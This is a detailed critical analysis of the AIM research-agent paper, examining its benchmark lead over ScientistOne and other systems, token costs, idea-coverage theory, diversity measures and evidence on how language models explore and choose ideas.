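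Those nine prompts account for two-thirds of AIM's lead on the second group of tasks. The human reference is only ten percentage points above the baseline, so a single prompt changes the score by almost two points. With a different set of 541 similar prompts, one model's accuracy would typically shift by about two percentage points, which is more than the gap between the two systems. Some of that shift would cancel out because both systems are tested on the same prompts, but repeated runs on one set can't be used to measure how much would remain.

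AdaEvolve reached about 46.3%, or 250 prompts, which Choi and colleagues attribute to a task that rewards fine-tuning a single recipe.

### How certain the lead is

AIM leads ScientistOne by 1.6 ± 0.9 points on the software tasks and 4.9 ± 1.6 on the others. These standard errors are calculated from the published ones, assuming that errors on different tasks are independent. The lead on the software tasks could plausibly be chance, while the lead on the others is about three times its standard error. On individual tasks, the gap exceeds twice its standard error only for encryption and data selection.

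AIM's average was higher than ScientistOne's on all ten tasks, which is stronger evidence of an advantage. If the two systems were equally good, this would happen about once in a thousand times. AIM therefore probably has a small advantage on these tasks.

Three runs give only a rough idea of how much a system's scores vary. DeepScientist's result on data selection, 19.4 ± 19.4, fits two runs that scored zero and one that scored about 58. (This also helps to settle an inconsistency in the AIM paper, which calls the same error figures standard errors in one place and standard deviations in another. Two zeros and a 58 have a standard error of 19.4 and a standard deviation of 34.)

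The averages also combine two kinds of scale. One point corresponds to about half a prompt on data selection and to a program that runs 11% faster on the task of matching 3D points, so the 4.9-point margin has no direct meaning in either unit.

The choice of tasks could favour AIM in ways the error figures don't capture. Choi and colleagues picked ten of AutoLab's 36 tasks, and say these vary in how many strategies are viable and how much depends on fine details of the code. Some of AIM's prompts are labelled version 1.6, so the team presumably revised the system several times, but it doesn't report which tasks guided the revisions. If it used the same ten, AIM would probably score somewhat lower on new tasks.

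Two of AIM's ten authors also helped write AutoLab, and at least five worked on ScientistOne, the strongest rival. The comparison with ScientistOne was probably fair, since the people who set it up knew it well. They had less experience with the other systems, although they gave Arbor a deeper tree than its default, which raised its average by 2.2 points. A replication by another team would help, but AIM's code is not public.

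### Time, executions and tokens

On Flash Attention, AIM reached its final score of 90.5% after 3.3 hours, while ScientistOne took 3.5 hours to reach 86.2% and AdaEvolve took 5.5 hours to reach 85.3%. AIM passed ScientistOne's final score after a little over an hour, 3.1 times sooner than ScientistOne reached it. This is the largest speed-up Choi and colleagues report. Part of it follows from AIM's higher final score, because a system that ends higher will usually pass its rival's best score before it finishes.

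AIM generally needed more executions than its rivals to reach its own best score. Choi and colleagues suggest that it spends its early rounds trying different directions. Because branches run in parallel, the extra executions don't necessarily take more time, but they do use more computing.

The cost in tokens depends on the comparison. To reach ScientistOne's best score, AIM used fewer tokens on nine of the ten tasks, and 3.4 times fewer on data selection. Over complete runs, it read more input than ScientistOne on six tasks and less on four. Both read far more than the other systems, as these averages for two tasks show (tokens in millions):

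| System | Flash Attention: input | Output | Score | 3D points: input | Output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 90.1 | 2.25 | 90.5 | 371.8 | 2.51 | 53.5 |
| ScientistOne | 70.3 | 1.77 | 86.2 | 351.2 | 2.15 | 52.1 |
| Arbor | 14.4 | 0.29 | 77.2 | 11.5 | 0.24 | 40.8 |
| AIRA (tree search) | 0.9 | 3.17 | 77.9 | 0.9 | 2.37 | 54.5 |

On Flash Attention, AIM used about 100 times as many input tokens as AIRA's tree search but produced fewer output tokens. Providers usually charge several times more for output than for input. If an output token costs six times as much as an input token, an AIM run costs about five times as much as an AIRA run. Discounts for repeated input would narrow the gap.

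AIM's extra token use led to a much better program on Flash Attention. On the 3D task, AIRA scored one point higher than AIM while reading about 1/400 as many tokens. On the Fourier transform, the two systems scored 56.4% and 56.5%, but AIM read 70.6 million tokens and AIRA read 0.7 million.

On the CUDA tasks, AIM and AIRA were both limited to 60 executions per run, but AIM called the language model more than 4,000 times per run, or about 70 times per permitted execution. AIRA called it about 120 times, or twice per execution. AIM's solvers could therefore do much more reading, editing and checking before each scored attempt.

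AIRA may not have used all its executions on the software tasks. If it also made two calls per execution on Flash Attention, its 121 calls amount to about 60 of the 300 executions allowed, and the six-hour limit must have stopped it. AIM may then have beaten AIRA on that task partly because it fit more work into the same time. ScientistOne made about as many calls as AIM on most tasks, so this problem hardly affects the comparison between those two.

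### Replacing the solver

Choi and colleagues repeated the five software tasks with Claude Code as the solver in both AIM and ScientistOne. They don't name the model Claude Code used.

| Task | ScientistOne with Claude Code | AIM with Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Flash Attention | 81.6 ± 3.5 | 84.5 ± 0.3 |
| Radix Sort | 67.4 ± 0.6 | 67.7 ± 0.2 |
| FFT Rust | 54.6 ± 0.3 | 55.4 ± 0.2 |
| AES128 Ctr | 66.9 ± 0.3 | 67.6 ± 0.6 |
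| Z-order Range Scan | 52.2 ± 0.1 | 52.2 ± 0.3 |
| Average | 64.5 | 65.5 |

AIM again did at least as well on every task, which suggests that its advantage doesn't depend on one solver. But the average lead shrank from 1.6 points to 0.9, and over 60% of the remaining lead came from Flash Attention. The solver mattered about as much as the manager. On Flash Attention, AIM with Claude Code scored 84.5%, below the 86.2% that ScientistOne scored with the original solver.

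### Comparison with a single agent

The AIM paper doesn't report results for an agent working alone without an idea manager. The closest substitute is the AutoLab study, where Xu and colleagues tested individual models in a plain scaffold on the same ten tasks. Their scores below, like AIM's, are averages over three runs.

| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | Claude Opus 4.6 alone | AIM with Gemini 3.1 Pro |
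|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Attention | 39 | 85 | 90.5 |
| Radix Sort | 64 | 71 | 69.5 |
| FFT Rust | 55 | 0 | 56.5 |
| AES128 Ctr | 69 | 75 | 66.4 |
| Z-order Range Scan | 20 | 45 | 52.1 |
| Moving MNIST World Model | 32 | 68 | 61.5 |
| Data Select IFEval | 49 | 64 | 61.8 |
| Huffman Decode | 38 | 45 | 43.4 |
| NTT Butterfly | 0 | 37 | 59.0 |
| ICP Correspondence Step | 52 | 55 | 53.5 |
| Average | 42 | 55 | 61.4 |

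AIM scored higher than Gemini alone on nine of the ten tasks, by 20 points on average. Claude Opus 4.6 alone scored higher than AIM on six. Claude's average is still lower than AIM's, largely because it scored zero in all three runs of the Fourier transform task. Without that task, the averages are 61% for Claude and 62% for AIM. On these tasks, switching from Gemini to a stronger model seems to have helped about as much as giving Gemini an idea manager, a literature-style brief and a more capable solver.

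The best runs on Flash Attention also show this. Gemini's times of 50 to 80 milliseconds score about 56–67% on AutoLab's scale. Claude reached 18 milliseconds, which scores about 93%, in about 40 minutes. AIM's average score of 90.5% corresponds to between 19 and 20 milliseconds, and it took 3.3 hours.

These comparisons are only indicative. The agents themselves reported the times in the Flash Attention case study, which come from the best of three runs, and Claude's average score was 85%. The two studies also used different machines and time limits. AIM had a longer limit on Flash Attention. It also had 24 hours each for the video task and data selection, while the single agents had four hours for the video task and eight for data selection.

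Longer time limits can change both scores and rankings. *Infrathon* (2026), a benchmark of 25 tasks in AI infrastructure, gave agents 12 to 24 hours per task. In 135 of 150 runs, the agent improved its best score in the second half of its time, and the ranking of the six models depended on when the researchers measured it. But Gemini might not have gained as much from extra hours, since it typically stopped after about a dozen steps in AutoLab.

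Much of AIM's gain over Gemini alone probably comes from making more attempts. Keeping the best of three runs, instead of averaging them, raises Gemini's score on Flash Attention from 39% to 69%, and AIM keeps the best of up to 25 branches. In the Flash Attention run described earlier, all five branches of AIM's first round scored between 72% and 76%, before AIM had any results to guide its choices. Most of the gain from Gemini's 39% to AIM's final 90.5% therefore came from the brief, the first ideas and the solver's repeated attempts, and the later rounds added about 14 points. On NTT Butterfly, Gemini alone scored zero every time. Half of all the rule violations that Xu and colleagues found, such as the use of forbidden functions, occurred on that task, so some of AIM's 59 points there may come simply from submitting valid code.

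A fairer test would give one Gemini agent AIM's full budget, or run 25 solvers on the initial ideas without a manager. *DAGLoop* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison partly like the first, using the same model with and without a newer system's added machinery. That system splits each proposed method into separate design decisions and tests each one by running the program with and without it, while keeping any other decisions it depends on. It averaged 64.6% on all 36 AutoLab tasks, compared with 58.3% for the plain scaffold that Xu and colleagues used. Wang and colleagues did not test AIM, and AIM's average over ten tasks can't be compared with an average over all 36.

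## Does trying more kinds of idea explain the results?

Choi and colleagues say that searching over ideas is useful because a system that chooses an idea before writing any code can deliberately spread its tests over many research directions. They argue that this helps most when a task has many plausible directions but few good ones. If this breadth explains AIM's results, AIM should try more kinds of idea than its rivals, and its lead should be largest on tasks where good directions are rare.

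### Counting research directions

In the theory, every program belongs to one research direction, which is the idea behind its code. The semantic coverage of a search, written C, is the number of different directions among the programs it has tested. Suppose a system tests four versions of the attention program, three that use tiling with different tile sizes and one that stores numbers at low precision. Its coverage is two, because the three tiling versions belong to the same direction.

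Proposition 1 states that N tests can cover at most N directions, because each program belongs to only one. A search that gives every test to a new idea reaches this limit, as long as the code carries out the idea. This is little more than counting. A solution-driven system, which edits programs, could also reach the limit if every edit moved to a new direction, and Choi and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They argue that an idea-driven system can decide in advance to try something different, while a solution-driven system gets variety only as a by-product of its edits.

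AIM tries far fewer directions than it could. On Flash Attention, 300 executions could cover 300 directions, but AIM tests at most 25 ideas. It probably covers fewer than 25 directions, since about 70% of the ideas it adds during a run build on earlier ones.

### The chance of finding a good direction

Proposition 2 connects coverage to success. Let K be the number of directions available for a task. The value of a direction is the best score that any program in it could reach. Let G be the number of near-best directions, meaning those whose value is within a chosen margin of the highest. If a search covers C directions, the chance that at least one of them is near-best is

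P(C) = 1 − (K−G choose C) / (K choose C).

"K choose C" is the number of ways to pick C directions out of K, so the fraction is the share of those picks that miss every good direction.

A simpler bound follows from working out the chance of missing one direction at a time:

1. The first direction misses with probability 1 − G/K.
2. After i misses, K − i directions remain and all G good ones are still among them, so the next direction misses with probability 1 − G/(K − i).
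3. None of these probabilities is larger than 1 − G/K, so the chance of missing C times in a row is at most (1 − G/K)^C.
4. Because 1 − x is never larger than e^(−x), that chance is at most e^(−CG/K).

To keep the chance of failure at or below δ, it is therefore enough to have

C ≥ (K/G) × ln(1/δ).

Suppose a task has 100 directions, of which five are near-best. For a 90% chance of success, δ is 0.1 and ln(1/δ) is 2.3, so the bound gives about 46 directions. The exact formula gives 37. The bound is higher because it doesn't account for each miss leaving fewer directions to try. After 36 misses, five of the remaining 64 directions are near-best, which is about 8%, up from 5% at the start.

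A run with 25 branches has about a 77% chance of including a good direction if every branch tries a different one. If the branches cover only ten directions, the chance falls to 42%. Breadth matters much less when good directions are common. If 50 of the 100 directions are good, a run needs to try at most about five for a 90% chance of including a good one.

### What the formula assumes

The formula holds only if every direction is equally likely to be near-best before the search begins, and a failure gives no clue about which other directions are good. Under those assumptions, a system that picked 25 directions at random would have the same 77% chance as AIM.

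AIM's design depends on the opposite assumption. Its model ranks untested ideas on the assumption that it can tell good ones from bad ones, and groups ideas on the assumption that a result for one is evidence about similar ones. Suppose the model could reliably identify 50 of the 100 directions as containing all five good ones. Using 25 branches on those 50 would succeed about 97% of the time, about as often as using 50 branches without a ranking. The propositions therefore support testing many directions, but not AIM's particular way of choosing them.

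The formula also counts a good direction as found once the search has tested any program in it, but a first attempt at a good idea may score badly. Suppose that three executions reveal the value of a good direction 10% of the time, and twelve reveal it 60% of the time. With 300 executions, a system could give three to each of the 100 directions. It would try all five good ones but recognise at least one of them only 41% of the time. Giving twelve executions to each of 25 randomly chosen directions would succeed 56% of the time. The 10% and 60% rates are invented, but the example shows how a broader search can do worse. Choi and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and suggest that future systems adjust the balance during a run, depending on how hard the ideas are to implement.

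It is also unclear what counts as one direction. In the Flash Attention run described earlier, AIM proposed eight cluster themes and tested ideas from seven. It covered nearly all the directions if each theme counts as one, but at most 25 out of a much larger number if each idea does. Choi and colleagues prove that the number of possible ideas is finite, because each idea is a text of limited length. But they give no way to estimate K or G for a real task, so nobody can use the formula to predict where AIM will do well.

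### How varied the searches were

To measure variety, Choi and colleagues ran every program that each system wrote through an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. They then averaged the distances between pairs of programs. The distance is 0 for two lists that point in the same direction and 1 for two at right angles. The table shows these distances and the systems' scores for two tasks.

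| System | Searches over | Flash Attention: distance | Score | Radix Sort: distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | Ideas | 0.115 | 90.5 | 0.060 | 69.5 |
| ScientistOne | Ideas | 0.120 | 86.2 | 0.066 | 68.7 |
| Arbor | Ideas | 0.040 | 77.2 | 0.068 | 58.2 |
| AIRA (tree search) | Programs | 0.031 | 77.9 | 0.034 | 61.3 |
| AdaEvolve | Programs | 0.030 | 85.3 | 0.050 | 62.4 |
| EvoX | Programs | 0.015 | 55.9 | 0.039 | 55.5 |

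On Flash Attention, AIM's programs were roughly four to eight times as varied as those of the systems that search over programs, but on Radix Sort the ratio was only 1.2 to 1.8. Choi and colleagues expected a smaller gap on Radix Sort because the main sorting algorithm is largely fixed and most progress comes from details of the code.

ScientistOne's ideas were slightly more varied than AIM's on both tasks, but AIM scored higher on both. Variety therefore can't explain AIM's lead over ScientistOne, and comparing these two systems best isolates the effect of how AIM manages its ideas.

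Breadth might still explain why AIM and ScientistOne both did better than the other systems, but the evidence is mixed. On Flash Attention, AdaEvolve and AIRA produced almost equally varied programs, yet AdaEvolve scored seven points higher. On Radix Sort, Arbor had the most varied programs and the second-lowest score. The theory also implies that AIM's lead over program search should be smaller on Radix Sort than on Flash Attention. Its lead over EvoX and AIRA was smaller, but its lead over AdaEvolve was 7.1 points on Radix Sort, compared with 5.2 on Flash Attention. This last comparison is uncertain because AdaEvolve's results on Flash Attention varied so much between runs.

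The distances may also reflect how the systems write code more than how many ideas they try. AIM's solvers seem to start from scratch in each branch, so two of them could write very different programs for the same idea. AdaEvolve edits existing programs, so a new version shares most of its text with the old one even if the edit changes the approach. Arbor's executors also start from the best code so far, which may be why its distance on Flash Attention is close to that of the program searches. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026), a study of why automated research gets stuck, reduces this problem by rewriting each program as a description of what it does, in a fixed format, and comparing the descriptions, which comes closer to comparing ideas.

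Choi and colleagues' main evidence on breadth uses a weaker measure. They compressed the embeddings to two dimensions, making each program a point on a plane. They then measured the area of each system's convex hull, which is the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around all of that system's points. Idea-driven systems generally had larger hulls, and the gap was much bigger on Flash Attention than on Radix Sort.

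Adding a point can enlarge a hull but never shrink it, so a system that tests more programs tends to get a larger area even if its programs are no more varied. If the points follow a bell curve in both dimensions, the hull around 300 of them is on average about 60% larger than the hull around 60. This could matter because AIRA's tree search may have completed only about 60 of its 300 executions on Flash Attention. A single unusual program can also enlarge the hull a lot. The average distance between pairs doesn't grow with the number of programs, so it is the better of the two measures.

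### Why AdaEvolve won on data selection

AdaEvolve, a program search, beat AIM by the largest margin of any system. It scored 82.7% to AIM's 61.8% on data selection, where the agent picks 5,000 training examples from a pool of 50,000 drawn from 19 sources.

Choi and colleagues conjecture that refining a single recipe, which combines keyword filters, length limits and a balance between sources, works well on this task. Small changes to such a recipe would tend to bring small, steady gains. AdaEvolve keeps its best program and can build on each gain, while AIM devotes much of its budget to different strategies. This explanation would fit the theory, since trying many kinds of idea helps little when a good direction is easy to find.

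AIM's own results give the conjecture only partial support. In the run described earlier, AIM had sorted its 33 ideas into four clusters by the third round, with these best scores:

| Cluster | Ideas | Tested | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting by properties such as source | 7 | 1 | 37.7% |
| Simple rules and varied vocabulary | 9 | 3 | 28.5% |
| Difficulty for the model being trained, and order of training | 8 | 2 | 19.3% |
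| Having a language model generate or judge answers | 9 | 2 | 13.7% |

The leading idea balanced the sources, as the conjecture would suggest. But only one of the four clusters came within five points of the best score, so good directions look rare on this task. On Flash Attention, which Choi and colleagues describe as having few good directions, the best scores of the four clusters tested in the first round were all within five points of one another, from 72.0% to 76.4%. These early scores don't show the best each direction could reach, but they suggest that trying more kinds of idea should have helped more on data selection, where AIM lost, than on Flash Attention, where it won.

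The same run also casts doubt on the idea that small changes bring small gains. When AIM added answer length to its leading idea, the score fell from 37.7% to 11.9%. The fine-tuned model answered 14 fewer of the 541 test prompts correctly. Small changes may affect scores on this task more than Choi and colleagues suppose, or the new solver may have failed to rebuild the original recipe from its description. If it failed because it didn't have the original code, AIM could gain some of AdaEvolve's advantage by giving each solver the parent program, without trying fewer kinds of idea.

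But keeping good programs isn't enough. AIRA's tree search also builds on earlier programs, and it scored only 38.4%. The margin between AdaEvolve and AIM is only about 11 prompts out of 541, so it is open to the same doubt as AIM's lead over ScientistOne on this task.

Choi and colleagues offered their explanation after seeing the result. A stronger test would be to estimate how common good directions are on several new tasks, for example by developing a random sample of ideas at length, and then check whether AIM's lead is larger on the tasks where good directions are rarer.

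### Evidence from other research agents

The best evidence that variety can improve results comes from an experiment by researchers at Meta, reported in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2025). They first examined 11,000 runs by agents built on six language models, on the 75 Kaggle competitions in MLE-bench. They recorded which types of machine-learning model, such as decision trees or image networks, each agent planned to train in its first five ideas. They measured variety as entropy, which is zero if every idea uses the same type and rises by one each time the number of equally common types doubles.

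Agents with more varied plans won more medals, with a correlation of 0.57. But the language models fell into two groups, and the stronger group produced more varied plans and was also more successful. General ability could therefore explain the correlation.

Audran-Reiss and colleagues dealt with this problem by using the same language model, DeepSeek-R1, throughout their experiment. They ran two AIRA agents on 22 competitions, ten times each. One version of the prompts encouraged variety, as AIRA normally does, and the other asked for similar ideas. With the prompts that asked for similar ideas, the share of competitions in which an agent planned at most two types of model rose from about 40% to 70%. The medal rate fell from 45.5% to 38.6% for the greedy agent and from 47.0% to 38.6% for the tree search.

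About half of that fall came from two competitions on text normalisation, which involves rewriting text in a standard form. The agents with similar ideas kept trying to use a language model called T5, and their programs kept running out of time. The normal agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other ideas that worked. Variety therefore helped partly by giving agents alternatives to ideas they couldn't implement. AIM probably needs these alternatives less because each solver can execute its code several times to repair it. The experiment also shows only that less variety than usual is harmful, and more than usual might not help.

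In an eight-task version of their benchmark, Zou and colleagues found that the link between variety and results depended on the task. The correlation was 0.84 for a task on learning new things without forgetting old ones, but −0.20 for one on estimating cause and effect. The choice of language model could also matter more than variety. The original AI Scientist wrote more varied programs with GPT-5 than with Gemini 2.5 Pro (28.5 against 20.9 on their measure of variety), but it came first on four tasks with Gemini and only one with GPT-5.

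A study of evolutionary search gives more support to refining good solutions than to trying more kinds of idea. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 language models on eight tasks. The best models made frequent small improvements and gradually concentrated on one region of the solution space. Weaker models moved around more and had occasional breakthroughs followed by long periods without progress. Novelty didn't predict the final score, and it helped only when the search stayed near solutions that already scored well.

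Concentrating on one region hurts a search if that region is poor. In one example from *Fork-and-Flush*, eight runs with the same starting point and language model finished with scores ranging from 68.3 to 100. The gaps remained wide even after the runs received much more computing time. Each run tended to stay within one group of similar programs, which the study calls an "idea basin", and some used most of their remaining budget refining approaches that could not match the best ones.

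Early scores can also lead a search towards poor ideas. *REI* (2026) reports that when researchers trained a language model to propose ideas by rewarding it for good results, its proposals narrowed to a few families of methods. In research on recommendation systems, for example, changing the formula for the training error can raise the score quickly, while modelling a user's several separate interests may take longer to raise it. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) discusses another system in which such training raised the average reward but not the highest one, as the ideas became simpler. AIM counts only the best result, so by its standard that training was no improvement. AIM doesn't train its model, but it ranks clusters partly by their early scores, so it could also neglect a direction that starts slowly.

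Counting directions also doesn't measure their quality. *IDEAgent* (2026) proposes a measure called Yield, the size of the largest set of ideas that all differ from one another and pass a quality threshold. Its system, which repairs weak ideas and compares new ones with those it has already finished or rejected, had 3.89 times the Yield of the best alternative across 32 computer-science topics. That result is for written proposals, but Yield could be applied to AIM by counting only the directions whose programs reached a certain score.

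AIM can cover only the directions that its language model proposes. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) generated 219,655 research ideas with five agent systems and five language models, starting each time from five published papers. Although the prompts asked for novel ideas, the average distance between two ideas was 0.554, 7.5% less than the 0.599 between human papers from the same research areas. The ideas also stayed closer to the starting papers than later human papers citing those papers did. Different language models often proposed similar ideas, with an average distance of 0.570 between ideas from two different models, still less than between human papers.

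Tang and Yang didn't test whether the ideas worked, and a narrower set of ideas can still contain the best one. But AIM starts from about ten ideas, all written by Gemini from a single brief. If Gemini never generates the best direction for a task, AIM won't find it by adding more branches.

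## Does a language model choose better than a fixed rule?

AIM scored higher than ScientistOne even though ScientistOne's programs were slightly more varied, so variety doesn't explain the difference. A possible explanation is that AIM's language model chose better ideas than ScientistOne's rule, which keeps the branches with the best scores.

A language model can use information that a fixed rule ignores, such as why a program failed, and it can judge ideas that have no results yet. A standard upper-confidence-bound rule has to test every option once before its formula applies. With 25 branches and a pool that could reach about 85 ideas, AIM would run out of budget during that first pass. To choose among untested ideas, a rule needs other information, such as the reviewer's scores in DeepScientist or results from similar ideas.

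AIM relies on its language model both to explore options and to pick the best one from past results. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested language models on both tasks using bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks from a set of options without knowing the average reward of each. The models helped to explore large sets of options that carry meaning, because they could suggest sensible candidates. But when they had to pick the best option from past results, they did worse than a simple linear regression, even on problems where the true relationship was not linear.

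### How well language models explore

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) ran one of the early tests in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. In the main problem, the model chose among five buttons for 100 rounds. One button gave a reward 60% of the time and each of the others 40% of the time. The only combination of model and prompt that explored well was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a summary of the average result for each button, and an instruction to reason step by step. The same set-up failed without the summary. In a longer test with the most basic prompt, GPT-4 stopped choosing the best button early on in more than 60% of runs and never went back to it.

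AIM's prompts have much in common with the one that worked. They include an instruction to explore and a summary of the results for each cluster. Gemini 3.1 Pro is also far more capable than GPT-4.

But newer models can still settle too early. Two of the AIM researchers, Hyeong Kyu Choi and Sharon Li, had shown this with colleagues in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), two months before the AIM paper. They had a model pass each of 50 simple arithmetic questions to one of two helpers, A, which was right 60% of the time, or B, which was right 50% of the time. Before each question, the model saw how often it had asked each helper and how often each had been right. Over 30 runs, an upper-confidence-bound rule gradually came to favour A. GPT-4, GPT-5 and the small model Qwen2.5-7B tended to pick one helper within the first few rounds and stay with it, even if it was the worse one.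 GPT-5 explored more than the other two models but still often settled early.

A follow-up with Qwen2.5-7B compared four ways of choosing between two helpers, one right 60% of the time and the other 40%. A run counted as locked in if it mostly used the worse helper in the last ten rounds. The last column is calculated from the published losses.

| Who chooses | Runs locked in to the worse helper | Questions sent to the worse helper |
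|---|---|---|
| The model, told to balance exploring and exploiting | 50% | 100 |
| The model, with the rule's formula in its prompt | 23% | 68 |
| The model, with scores that a calculator worked out from the formula | 0% | 50 |
| The rule alone | 0% | 49 |

The model could follow the rule's scores but could not reliably calculate them. AIM's prompts are closest to the first row, since they call for a balance and provide no computed measure of uncertainty. But the model tested was a small one from 2024, and the options had no content to read.

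Choi, Li and colleagues also tested a setting with content, in which ten agents each held one passage and had to find the agents whose passages answered a question. Agents that chose for themselves did worse than agents that chose at random. A rule with an uncertainty bonus, using the same information about the agents' answers, did much better.

Two other studies report similar failures. *Failing to Explore* (2026) tested models on several interactive tasks in which they had a limited number of queries to find the best solution. Simple strategies that explored first and exploited later beat the models on every task. When searching for the highest point of a landscape, the models often settled on a local peak and spent most of their remaining queries near it.

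*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) simulated noisy laboratory experiments in which an agent divided a fixed budget between testing new candidates and retesting promising ones. Three of the five models spent most of the budget on retests, while another relied on single readings on artificial data. On that data, every model's final pick was worse than a basic script's. Giving the models a list of untried candidates reduced retesting, and two models then chose much better on real protein data.

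AIM always gives its model such a list and doesn't let it test an idea twice, which rules out excessive repeat testing. But this limit also means that AIM has to rely on a single score for each idea.

The best evidence in AIM's favour comes from *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, on grid maps that were hidden until the agent walked through them. The agent had to find a set of locations and complete them in the right order. The researchers replaced all the names with meaningless codes so that general knowledge could not help. They counted an exploration error when the agent still had more map to uncover but made a move that no sensible strategy would include, such as circling through cells it had already seen.

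Exploration errors strongly predicted success (R² = 0.947), while exploitation errors barely predicted it (R² = 0.006). Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 both completed every map, but Gemini kept exploring for longer. Scaffolding also helped weaker models a lot. A prompt that emphasised exploration raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 63% to 80%, and a structured record of what it had seen raised it to 93%.

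AIM provides both kinds of help, and its model seems able to explore systematically. But research ideas are harder to assess than cells on a map, because a dozen executions give only a rough measure of an idea, while one visit reveals everything about a cell. Meaningful names can also change how a model explores. When Park and colleagues replaced the codes with steps in cooking pasta, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 15% to 45%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a smaller relative of AIM's model, made more exploration errors than it had with the codes and succeeded no more often.

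### Removing parts of AIM

Choi and colleagues tested AIM's choices on Flash Attention by removing or replacing parts of the system. Each score shown below with an error is the average of three runs, and the error is the standard error. The AIM paper doesn't report errors for the other two scores. The last column is approximate because it uses AutoLab's original timings.

| Version of AIM | Score | Extra running time of the program |
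|---|---|---|
| Full system | 90.5 ± 0.8 | – |
| Predicts scores instead of ranks | 89.3 ± 1.2 | 5% |
| No explore or exploit labels | 89.2 | 5% |
| No grouping | 89.0 ± 0.4 | 6% |
| Fixed schedule of five rounds with five branches | 88.1 | 10% |
| No ranking | 87.9 ± 1.2 | 11% |
| No grouping or ranking | 85.9 ± 2.7 | 20% |
| Clusters made from embeddings | 83.4 ± 2.8 | 33% |

AIM's full system scored highest, and Choi and colleagues conclude that the results support all of its central design choices. But most of the gaps between the full system and the other versions are small compared with their standard errors. Removing both grouping and ranking lowered the score by 4.6 points, with a standard error of 2.8 on the difference. The gap for embeddings is 7.1 points, or about 2.4 standard errors. With only three runs of each version, a gap usually needs to be three or four standard errors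 wide to be convincing.

The full system's first place also adds little evidence. There were nine versions, counting the one without the auditor, so if all were equally good, the full system would still come first one time in nine. All the tests use one task, and if the team developed AIM partly on that task, the full version had an advantage over the altered ones.

AIM's explore and exploit labels are meant to directly address the finding that models explore poorly. Removing them lowered performance by 1.3 points, among the smallest losses in the table. The model may explore well enough on its own, or the rest of the prompt may already lead it to explore.

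A language model chose which ideas to test in every version, even when the grouping and ranking steps were removed and it chose from a plain list. Only two tests replaced any of the model's other decisions with a fixed procedure. One replaced the Resource Planner with a fixed schedule. The other used a standard clustering algorithm to group ideas by how close their embeddings were, and that version did worse than one with no clusters. Choi and colleagues suggest that general-purpose embeddings miss relationships that matter for a particular task, such as two ideas with different wording that both reduce memory traffic. If the result holds up, it is the best evidence in these tests that having a model read the ideas helps.

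No test replaces AIM's choices with an upper-confidence-bound rule while keeping its other parts, and that comparison is needed to show that a model chooses better. One version could keep the clusters, lessons, auditor and solver, but use the rule to pick a cluster for each branch and take an idea from that cluster at random. Another could show the model the rule's scores and let it decide, as in the test with the calculator. DeepScientist uses an upper-confidence-bound rule and scored lower than AIM on average, but the two systems differ in so many other ways that the gap can't be attributed to the rule.

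### How well AIM ranks its clusters

Choi and colleagues also checked whether the model's ranking of clusters agreed with the scores that followed. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n clusters without ties, it is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a cluster's predicted and actual position. If the model puts four clusters in the right order except that it swaps the first two, the sum of d² is 2 and the correlation is 0.8.

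The average correlation on the five software tasks ranged from 0.56 to 0.91, with a mean of about 0.71. AIM never has more than five clusters and usually runs fewer than five branches in a round, so each correlation may compare only a few clusters. With three clusters, a random order has a correlation of at least 0.5 half the time. The overall figure is unlikely to be due to luck because it averages many rounds across five tasks, but that doesn't show that the model's judgement is the cause.

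The prompt includes an instruction to favour clusters with a high best score. The AIM paper gives four example rankings from after the first round. Sorting the clusters by their best score so far, with untested clusters last, reproduces the model's order exactly in three of them. In the fourth, the only difference is that the model treated clusters with best scores of 0.753 and 0.720 as tied.

The correlation may therefore arise mostly because directions that have done well tend to do well again. Choi and colleagues would need to report the correlation for the simple sort as well to show what the model adds. They report that agreement generally improved after the first rounds. On Radix Sort, the initial ranking was poor and later ones were nearly perfect. In the first round the model has no scores and must rely on what the ideas propose, so this pattern suggests that the scores accounted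 for much of the agreement in later rounds.

The shift from exploring to exploiting during a run is no better evidence that the model chooses better than a fixed rule. An upper-confidence-bound rule would shift in the same way, because its bonus for uncertainty shrinks as results come in. At any point in a run, a cluster with nine results gets a third of the bonus of a cluster with one result.

### Choosing an idea within a cluster

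A model's ability to read should matter most when it chooses among the untested ideas in a cluster, because those ideas have no scores of their own to sort by. When the model ranked clusters in the third round of the data-selection run described earlier, it put the one with the best result so far first. An upper-confidence-bound rule would have picked the same cluster, whatever weight it gave to uncertainty, because that cluster had both the highest average and the fewest tests.

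The model and such a rule could differ only in which of the cluster's six untested ideas they picked. The model's top-ranked idea, a refinement of the cluster's best one, scored 0.119, and a rule that builds on the best result so far might well have picked it too. The model's fifth-ranked idea scored 0.377 and tied for the best result, but AIM tested it only because one branch had an instruction to explore. A random choice among the six could also have picked it.

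The gap between the two scores is only 14 test prompts, so some of it may be due to chance. The opposite happened in the third round of a run on Radix Sort, where AIM again tested a top-ranked idea and the one ranked fifth of six in the same cluster. The top-ranked idea scored 0.661, a new best, and the other scored 0.536. Two ideas had tied for first place, and the model chose the one whose parent had the highest score in the run, which a fixed rule could easily have done too.

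Two cases are too few to show whether the model ranks ideas well. AIM's runs on the software tasks could supply up to 375 tested ideas, each ranked before its test and scored after it. Choi and colleagues report the correlation only for clusters. The same correlation for individual ideas would measure how well the model judges ideas before they are tested, which is its supposed advantage over a fixed rule.

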